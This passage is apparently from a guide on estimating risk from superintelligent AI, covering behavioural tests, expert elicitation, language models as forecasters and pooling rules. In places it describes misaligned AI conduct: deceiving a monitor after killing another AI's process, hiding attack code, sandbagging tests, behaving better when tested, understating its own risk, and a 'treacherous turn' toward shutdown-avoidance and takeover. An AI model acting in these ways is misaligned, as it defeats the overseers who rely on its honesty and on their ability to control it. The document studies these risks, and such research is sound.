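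To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers ran 400 simulated cases in closed environments, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an AI is short of memory on a shared computer and can kill another AI's process to free some up, then describe this to the monitor as routine maintenance. A case counted as a failure only if the AI took the harmful action and the monitor missed it. Across all combinations of model and scenario, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.57, so differences in score account for about a third of the variation in failures. The correlation between each model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84. That figure is higher partly because averaging smooths out the differences between scenarios, and it is based on only 13 data points.

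The result is encouraging, since short tests take far fewer resources than long simulations. But the researchers built each scenario around the same traits they had scored, so some correlation was likely. In some scenarios, the instructions also pushed the AI towards the harm. In one, the instructions were to keep a hidden copy of attack code before deleting the original. An AI that does so may be obedient rather than misaligned, and an ASI could be unsafe without being either. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an older model, so a stronger one might have caught more of the failures.

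A score of 0.10 does not mean a 10% chance of catastrophe, because the score has no time period or defined harm and depends on the difficulty of the tests. If harder capability tests halved every model's C, all the loss-of-control scores would halve too, even though the models would be just as dangerous. Reading the scores as probabilities also gives strange results. Thirteen models that each scored 0.10 would have a 75% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, if their risks were independent.

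The minister's analysts could still use the score as a key risk indicator by asking experts how much P4 should change if the developer's AI scored 0.17 instead of 0.06. The separate factors may be more useful than the total. The researchers retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the motives where it had scored worst and told its monitor which kinds of evasion to look for. The model's failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability.

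### Extrapolating to much more capable AI

All of this evidence comes from systems that are not superintelligent. Touzet and colleagues warn that laboratory behaviour is an uncertain guide even to how the same AI will behave elsewhere, and call for validated ways to translate laboratory results into real-world risk. For an ASI, analysts must also extrapolate from current AI to a far more capable system.

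Extending a trend line is risky because an AI's abilities can suddenly start to matter. In Murray and colleagues' scenario of an attack on a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI that mastered the benchmarks probably could. Someone who had studied only the earlier models would have seen almost no effect. Benchmarks also have a maximum score. An ASI would presumably reach it on both Cybench and BountyBench, but a much weaker AI might too, in which case their scores would be identical.

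It isn't clear that AI motives follow a trend that analysts could extend to ASI. In the behavioural framework's tests, three Qwen models scored 18–33% higher on misaligned motive when they reasoned before answering. Yet among the most capable models, the overall loss-of-control score didn't rise steadily with ability. Analysts could use these results to argue that an ASI's goals would be worse than those of current AI, or that its developers' choices would matter more than its intelligence.

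Experts often adjust their estimates for this uncertainty without saying so, which makes it impossible to tell how much of a figure comes from evidence. It is better to give the uncertainty its own parameter, here called *transfer*, which is the probability that findings about current AI also hold for an ASI. A record for P4 might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Entry | Value | Basis |
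|---|---|---|
| Chance that safe-goal attempts fail, if findings transfer | 10% | Tests and incidents |
| Chance that they fail, if findings don't transfer | 60% | Theory and expert opinion |
| Transfer | 30% | How well past findings have lasted |
| Overall chance that they fail | 45% | (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 60%) |

The record shows what kind of research would help. If new experiments on current AI cut the 10% to 5%, the overall figure would fall only from 45% to 43.5%. If researchers instead found good reasons to raise the probability of transfer from 30% to 60%, the overall figure would fall to 30%. A developer that reports better results on its current models therefore gives the minister little reassurance about an ASI unless it can also explain why those results should hold for the ASI.

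Analysts can roughly estimate transfer by checking how often findings about one generation of AI held for the next. Baum's judgement that language models were poor at hacking and planning held for about two years. In peralice's small experiment, a hint that the task was a test hardly affected Fable 5.1's cheating but greatly reduced Fable 5.2's. If 70% of findings hold from each generation to the next and an ASI is three generations away, about 34% would hold for the ASI. The analysts might lower this to 30%, because an ASI could differ from its predecessors more than they differ from one another. Findings that an AI *can* do something should get a higher transfer value than findings that it can't.

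The same doubt affects containment, so transfer should be one variable in the model with arrows to both P3 and P4. Suppose containment fails with probability 20% if findings transfer and 80% if they don't, for a weighted average of 62%. Multiplying this by the 45% chance of unsafe goals gives a 28% chance that both fail. The correct figure is (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6), or 34%. It is higher because both failures are more likely when findings don't transfer. Since P4 assumes that containment has failed, its value in ASI-PATH should be 55% rather than 45%.

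Murray and colleagues point out that if evaluators don't try hard enough to bring out what an AI can do, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its test scores will be too low. They expect the probability of this to matter more than any other parameter once modellers include it. The minister's analysts should therefore add a second shared variable, for whether the tests revealed the AI's full abilities, and connect it to every parameter that relies on a capability score.

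## Asking experts, and asking language models

No test or incident provides evidence about P5 or P6, and *transfer* is mostly a judgement, so the minister's analysts have to estimate these numbers through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from people with relevant knowledge. Informal advice is quicker, but it leaves no record of small details that can change the answer, such as whether an expert gives a range before or after a best guess.

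### Running an elicitation

Anca Hanea, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has designed and run elicitations since 2009. She told Vorbach, in *Structured Expert Judgment*, that researchers should collect experts' estimates as rigorously as any other data, through a documented process that others could repeat.

The analysts first choose a panel. Hanea looks for variety in worldview, age, gender and experience, because people tend to judge from the first examples that come to mind, and a varied group has more examples to draw on. The minister's analysts will probably need several panels. Security engineers could estimate P3 (containment fails) and people who train AI models could estimate P4 (attempts to give the AI safe goals fail), but P6 partly concerns deterrence, which military strategists may understand better. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop noted that few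 people know both a risk area and AI development well.

Everyone on a panel receives the same evidence pack, which contains the minister's specification, the definition of the condition and the graded evidence log. In a training session, they learn about the common biases and practise giving ranges.

Each question should cover one parameter and state what the expert should assume. For P6, it might read: "Suppose that an ASI has escaped containment and has unsafe goals, which neither its developers nor its own reasoning corrected. What is the probability that nothing deters it from acting on them?" Hanea prefers to ask about a model's inputs, partly because experts who want to bias the final result can't easily tell which answers would do so. ASI-PATH offers little of this protection, since raising any of the six factors obviously raises the risk. Giving the factors to different panels at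 least prevents one person from adjusting all of them.

Experts should give a range before their best guess. People who start with a best guess tend to anchor on it and add too narrow a margin, while thinking about the extremes first gives them two anchors. For the ransomware scenario in their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They requested these estimates, with written reasons, for 50 combinations of risk factor and AI ability, or 200 numbers per expert.

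Because experts choose their own confidence levels, analysts have to adjust the ranges before comparing them. Suppose one expert's best guess for P6 is 0.8, with a range of 0.7 to 0.9 and 60% confidence. To convert this to a 90% range, analysts can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 0.65 to 0.95.

The experts give their first answers privately, then discuss them using a chart that shows all the estimates without names. Hanea finds that people who have already worked out their own answer need a good argument to abandon it. As facilitator, she prefers not to know who the most eminent person in the room is. She sometimes proposes an absurd number, because experts find it easier to explain why a figure is ridiculous than to defend their own.

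Then everyone answers again, also in private. Nobody has to agree, and someone who seemed to agree with their boss during the discussion can leave their estimate unchanged. The analysts combine the final answers using a rule they chose in advance.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the **Delphi method** in the 1950s. In its usual form, experts answer questions in rounds without meeting. Between rounds, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments.

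*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports MIT's Delphi survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered up to three times between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. Between rounds they saw histograms of the answers, other people's comments, and summaries of those comments. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, instead of choosing one, to show how uncertain they were. After three rounds, they still disagreed sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe.

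**IDEA** (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Hanea helped to develop, is a modified Delphi method. The main change is that experts talk to one another between two private rounds. They can question an argument directly and clear up misunderstandings quickly, but a forceful speaker has more influence than an anonymous summary would allow.

**Cooke's classical model**, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives some experts more weight than others. Experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the analysts know or soon will. They get more weight if they are *calibrated*, meaning the truth falls inside their ranges as often as it should, and *informative*, meaning their ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Analysts can also use these weights at the end of an IDEA exercise.

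Suppose three experts each answer ten test questions by giving a low, a middle and a high value. The expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value, and a 5% chance of being above the high value. These values create four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

| Expert | True answers in each band | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
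|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 78% |
| Boris | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 3% |
| Clara | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.165 | 19% |

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the expected pattern this badly or worse through bad luck. To find it, analysts calculate

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers in a band and p is the share that should be there. They then look up the result in a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom). Boris's result is 10.6, which a calibrated expert would reach or exceed only 1.4% of the time. The information score measures how much narrower an expert's ranges are than those of someone who knows nothing. The information scores here are invented.

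Boris's ranges missed five of the ten answers when they should have missed about one. They were twice as informative as Amina's, but that doesn't make up for a calibration score about fifty times lower. Clara's ranges contained all ten answers, mostly because they were very wide.

If the three estimate P6 at 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, their simple average is 0.57 and their weighted average is 0.75. Ten questions are not much evidence for such a large change, since even a perfectly calibrated expert would miss three or more of them about 7% of the time.

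### Test questions and short-range skill

Hanea supports test questions but admits they are hard to find. They should call for the same kind of thinking as the real questions, and the experts shouldn't be able to look up the answers. She often relies on insiders who can supply unpublished results. Volcanologists have used the method for so long that they have a published catalogue of questions to adapt.

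For P3, the minister's analysts could ask AISI for an unpublished result to use as a test question, such as how often a new model escaped from a particular sandbox. They could also use tests that will finish within a few months. Nobody has observed anything comparable for P5 or P6, and an expert who predicts sandbox escapes accurately hasn't shown any insight into whether a superintelligence would give in to a threat. Even in established fields, no theorem guarantees that people who do well on the test questions will do well on the real ones, although Hanea says collected studies have so far found the test questions useful.

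The best evidence on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to existential risk comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

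Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so giving more weight to the most accurate forecasters would hardly have changed the group's view of that risk. Performance weights may therefore help the minister's model less than they help in volcanology. Short-range skill could still be useful for long-range forecasting, but nobody yet knows which long-range forecasts are right.

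The tournament also gives reason not to expect too much from discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, yet specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's views. Discussion can reveal that two people read a question differently, but it is less likely to change their broader view of how technology develops.

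### How the panel and the wording shape the answer

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Other respondents were given a version of the question with a 100-year limit, or one about humans failing to control advanced AI.

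*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event almost the same question. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

| Group | Cause in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
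| AI researchers | Future AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers | Failure to control advanced AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Harvard audience | Future AI advances | None | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| AI safety leaders | Any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Safety leaders and AI researchers answered different questions, so the fivefold gap between their answers doesn't mean that safety leaders think AI is five times as dangerous. The safety leaders' question had a deadline, which should lower their estimates, but it also covered nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes, which should raise them. Some safety leaders also thought extinction much less likely than disempowerment, and the group disagreed about whether a future in which AI makes the decisions but human values survive would count.

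The researchers' answers depended heavily on the question's wording. Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine.

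The Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers' median on nearly the same question, which is the clearest sign that selection matters. People who attend an event about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it already. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question also mentioned unimpeded AI development, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and was asked more than two years later.

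Invitations can also affect who responds. Grace and colleagues described their survey vaguely, offered $50 and got answers from 15% of the researchers they reached. They looked for signs that the other 85% held different views and found no large differences. Müller and Bostrom were less careful in an earlier survey. In their invitation to the 100 most-cited people in AI, reproduced in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they wrote that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who found that title silly had a reason not to reply.

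Neither AI researchers nor safety specialists make a neutral panel. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Safety specialists know the arguments better, but many chose the field because they already found those arguments convincing. The analysts should recruit from both groups, include informed sceptics, and publish each group's answers separately.

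Panellists may also have a financial interest in the answer. The developer's employees could lose money if the minister forbids the project, while a safety organisation may find it easier to raise funds if the risk looks high. Forecasting tournaments counter this by rewarding accuracy, but that incentive fails for human extinction because nobody would be alive to receive the reward. Hanea considers such biases impossible to control with a single expert, so the minister has good reason not to rely on one trusted adviser.

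Anchoring is most dangerous when probabilities are very small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some rare events. The analysts could show these odds to half of each panel. If the two halves give very different answers, the estimate depends more on how the question is presented than on what the experts know.

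### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three or four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and several years. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether language models could do the experts' job.

A language model took on five personas, such as a malware specialist and a former intelligence analyst, and produced an estimate with reasons for each. Another model, acting as mediator, summarised the answers without identifying which persona gave each one. The personas then revised their estimates.

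Lorenz and Fritz first tested the personas on questions with known answers. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one AI agent's success rate and asked the personas to estimate it from the other results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true values was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other agents. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared. Memorised scores don't fully explain the accuracy, because the models' errors were about three to four times larger when they had to recall the Cybench results from memory.

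This is impressive, but filling a gap in a table is much easier than estimating P4. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent shown to the personas. Anyone using evidence from current AI to judge an ASI is in the same position. The personas were also overconfident, since their plausible ranges contained the true value only 39–80% of the time.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts:

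- **Malware.** The experts estimated how much AI would help people develop malware. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.
- **Ransomware.** Models and humans gave similar probabilities in Steve Barrett and colleagues' ransomware scenario but disagreed about quantities. Starting from 10 gangs, the human median with the most capable AI was 30. GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175.
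- **Melting ice sheets.** For 2050 under strong warming, both models expected about half as much sea-level rise as the human experts. By 2300, the two models' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Agreement was strongest close to a known starting point and weakest for distant extrapolations, which make up most of the important questions in a model of superintelligence.

The personas added little variety. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models, not by the final spread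 within a panel.

One ransomware question shows how a panel of personas can agree on a mistake. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average payment among victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. In each panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus persona read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was much higher than the rest, that persona cut its answer to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were mixing up two quantities.

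Lorenz and Fritz had to read the models' reasoning to find the cause, because the Opus personas' written explanations didn't mention the multiplication. They reworded the question and ran it again, and the discrepancy disappeared. With human experts, they would have had to reconvene the panel. The two ransomware panels cost about $11 and $76 and took less than 11 minutes each.

### Why 241 models agree on 10%

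In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers Grace and colleagues' first question, word for word. The models' average answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied less than the human researchers' answers, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 23.0 percentage points.

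This agreement is weaker evidence that the risk is well understood than agreement among 241 experts would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included earlier surveys and arguments about the same question. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably aren't independent judgements and may reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by the developers' training. Newer models gave even more similar answers than older ones, which could be because they assess the risk better or just because they share more training data.

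Shared sources greatly reduce the value of extra opinions. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than 10. Nobody has measured the correlation for existential risk, because that would require knowing the right answer.

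The analysts could also count the same evidence twice. If the models' answers partly repeat the researchers' survey, averaging the two gives the survey more weight than the analysts intended.

Some of Kauk's results don't look like repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the models' ranges. More capable models may have information that weaker ones lack, or their developers may train them differently, but price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

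Jackson and colleagues describe another problem, specific to AI risk, which they call circularity. The tool making the estimate belongs to the same family of systems as the one whose danger it is estimating. Suppose the minister's analysts ask the developer's latest model to estimate P4. If training can produce an AI that hides unsafe goals, P4 is high, but an AI with such goals would have a reason to give a low estimate. The analysts might therefore get a low estimate whether the risk was low or high, so they would learn very little from it. An honest model could also be wrong, because its developer's training influences how it describes its own safety.

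Human experts have conflicts of interest too, and some work for the companies they are assessing. But the minister can recruit experts with opposing interests, while models from rival developers may share the same flaw. Circularity is also a much smaller problem for some parameters than for others. For example, there is little obvious reason for it to distort a language model's estimate of how long a firm takes to recover from ransomware.

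### Combining models with human review

The best argument for using language models is that the alternative is often no elicitation at all. Experts are scarce, a detailed model may need hundreds of estimates, and evidence about AI can go out of date before a human panel has finished. But language models can't yet fully replace people, even in ordinary forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on a public leaderboard. It argues against trusting studies that claim otherwise based on past questions, because the AI can come across the answers during its research.

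Jackson and colleagues add that officials may not accept an AI's estimate even if it is accurate. A minister who permitted an AI project based on an AI's estimate that it was safe would find the decision hard to defend. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight.

The minister's analysts could begin by giving their draft questions to models from several developers. If the answers reflect different readings of a question, people may read it differently too, and the analysts can reword it before taking up the panel's time. They can also use the models to help prepare the evidence pack, provided that someone checks it against the sources.

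The human experts should give their first private answers before seeing any model's estimate, so that they don't anchor on it. During the discussion, the facilitator can introduce arguments from the models' output that the panel missed, without sharing the models' estimates. Hanea sees a similar role for AI in summarising discussions and prompting experts to consider alternatives.

For parameters with plenty of data, such as how often current AI agents escape from a given type of sandbox, the analysts could use a language model's estimate provisionally until a named expert has reviewed it. They should report the language models' estimates for P4, P5 and P6 separately and keep them out of the main calculation, because these parameters have the weakest evidence and circularity is most serious for P4.

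Models are also useful after the panel has finished. When a new test result arrives, the analysts can ask a model the same questions with and without it. Lorenz and Fritz did this for the ice sheets, and including observations made after the original study lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11–28%. If a new finding about AI moved the models' estimates of P3 that much, the analysts would have a good reason to consult the security engineers again.

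## Combining experts who disagree

After the elicitation, the minister's analysts may have estimates of P4 (attempts to give the AI safe goals fail) as far apart as 0.4 and 0.9. They can *pool* the estimates, combining them into one probability by a stated rule, or run the model separately for each view and report both results. If they pool, they also have to choose the rule and when in the calculation to apply it.

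### Bostrom and Goertzel

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) was apparently the first attempt to put experts' conflicting views into a model of ASI risk. It covers three disagreements between Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, each of which affects one parameter of ASI-PATH.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people can detect bad values in an AI that is still less intelligent than they are. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realises that people would reprogram it if they knew its real values, pretends to share theirs, and strikes once it is strong enough. Goertzel replies that keeping up many lies quickly becomes complicated. He expects an AI to reveal its bad values before it learns to hide them, which Baum and colleagues call the "sordid stumble". People can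 contain an AI more easily if they notice the problem early, so P3 (containment fails) is lower on Goertzel's view.

They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values, which affects P4. Bostrom argues that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build than one with anything like human values. Goertzel accepts that human values are harder to learn than most things, but points out that AIs are getting better at learning complex things. Baum and colleagues add that nearly every human has acceptable values while almost none could take over the world, so good values may also be easier for an AI to acquire than the ability to take over. They concede that AI minds may be too different from human ones for this to hold.

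P5 depends on whether an AI with bad values would develop good ones by itself. Bostrom thinks it would protect its current goals, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue the current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds may converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. He admits that these values could be abstract enough to permit things people would find abhorrent. Convergence could also draw an AI away from good values people had given it. In ASI-PATH, that would have to count as a failure of human attempts, so Goertzel's reason for a lower P5 is also a reason to raise his P4 slightly.

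| Parameter | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P4: human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| P5: the AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Baum and colleagues, not the two men, chose these numbers for illustration, and say they put little effort into choosing them. The weights are their tentative judgement of whose argument is stronger. Because the dispute doesn't concern P1, P2 and P6, they also set all three to 1.

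Multiplying the three values gives a risk of 0.51 on Bostrom's view and 0.10 on Goertzel's. Baum and colleagues take a weighted average of the two views for each parameter and multiply the averages, which gives 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 = 0.25. Equal weights give 0.26, which is close only by coincidence. Baum and colleagues give Goertzel most of the weight on P3 and P4, which lowers the risk, and Bostrom most of the weight on P5, which raises it.

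None of these figures is a serious estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Baum and colleagues think P2, the probability that someone builds a seed AI, is well below 1. If it were 0.3, the 0.25 would fall to 0.08. They warn that 0.25 may be too high by several orders of magnitude, and that considering positions neither man holds could change it to almost any value.

The model is more useful for showing where the experts disagree. Bostrom's values for P3, P4 and P5 are 1.2, 2.25 and 1.9 times Goertzel's, and these ratios multiply to give the fivefold gap. If the values are roughly right, evidence about how hard it is to give an AI good values would do most to settle the argument, while evidence about P3 would do little.

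The weights on P3 are out of date. Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn only 10% partly because the AIs of 2017 were far from able to outwit people with lies. Since then, some models have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them, which supports Bostrom's view. Evaluators have also caught models misbehaving openly, as Goertzel would expect. But swapping the two weights on P3 would raise the overall result only from 0.25 to 0.29.

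### Averaging the parameters or the answers

Baum and colleagues average the two men's views on each parameter before multiplying. Calculating each man's final answer first and then averaging the two with equal weights would give (0.51 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.31 rather than 0.26.

The results differ because averaging each parameter includes cases where each man is right on some points and wrong on others. With three points in dispute, there are eight combinations of who is right. The risk ranges from 0.10 if Goertzel is right about everything to 0.51 if Bostrom is, and averages 0.26 across all eight. Averaging the final answers uses only those two extremes.

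P4 applies only if containment has already failed, and that failure would be some evidence for Bostrom, who thought failure more likely. An analyst who started with equal weights and treated each man's views as a package would put 55% on Bostrom after containment failed and 73% after human attempts at safe goals failed too. The weighted averages for the three parameters would be 0.55, 0.67 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.31.

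Averaging the final answers is therefore right if each expert is either right on every parameter or wrong on every parameter, while averaging each parameter is right if being correct on one has no bearing on the others. Bostrom and Goertzel are closer to the second case, since how well a weak AI can lie, how easily it can learn human values and what superintelligent minds converge on are fairly separate questions. But they overlap somewhat, because if AI minds turn out to resemble human ones, that would favour Goertzel on both P4 and P5. The best figure on these inputs is therefore probably between 0.26 and 0.31.

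Averaging each parameter separately can also give a higher risk than any of the experts would. Suppose one expert gives two conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Each thinks the overall risk is 9%, but averaging their estimates for each condition first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The minister's analysts can't avoid combining parameter by parameter, because they use different panels for different conditions. They can at least ask a few people to estimate every parameter, and check whether the combined result is higher or lower than the overall risk implied by each person's estimates.

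### An attempt to settle the disagreement

Analysts might hope to bring two views closer together before pooling them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For the study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

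Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They debated in an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each summarised the other's position. They also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100.

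| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (start of project) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (end of project) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
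| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap on existential catastrophe shrank slightly, but mostly not because of the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that resembled an argument from the project, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

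Misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement either. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

Very few near-term events would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.5. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at only 1%. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the case in which METR doesn't find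 these abilities and the concerned group lowers its forecasts slightly.

Other events would push the groups further apart. Participants considered whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group's median forecast would fall to 6% if they did and rise to about 32% if they didn't, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. For both groups, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds.

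The two groups disagree partly about timing. Both expected very capable AI this century and gave similar odds of a severe harm within a thousand years, but the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100. The definition of "existential catastrophe" also explains some of the disagreement, since it meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The groups' estimates for that outcome differed by a factor of 250 at the start, but their estimates for the deaths of 60% of humanity, which is closer to the outcome in the minister's specification, differed by a factor of 32.

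The rest of the disagreement seems to come from broader views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and to the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly concluded from podcast interviews with leading AI optimists and pessimists that the two groups differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and less in their moral values.

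The result is discouraging for anyone who expects discussion to produce a consensus, but the project was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed strongly. The project's forecasts are also more than three years old, so they don't show what the same people would say about AI in late 2026. It is not unusual for people to change their minds in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

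### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Suppose an analyst has to turn the groups' final forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, into one number. *Linear pooling* takes the ordinary average, which is 10%. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58, a probability of 1.7%.

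The choice of pooling rule hardly matters for less extreme forecasts. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of 0.3 and 0.8, which linear pooling combines into 0.55 and logarithmic pooling into 0.57. The paper also proves that the two rules always give results on the same side of 50%. That doesn't help with catastrophic risks, for which governments would set limits far below 50%. If the limit were 5%, the combined forecast from 20% and 0.12% would exceed it under linear pooling but not under logarithmic pooling.

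Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining experts' estimates depends on how the estimates are related. The table applies this to the two groups' forecasts.

| Rule | When it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | One of two alternatives holds, each equally likely, and each forecast is right for one of them | 10% |
| Logarithmic pooling | The forecasts repeat the same evidence | 1.7% |
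| Multiplying the odds | The experts have independent evidence and both started from 50% | 0.03% |

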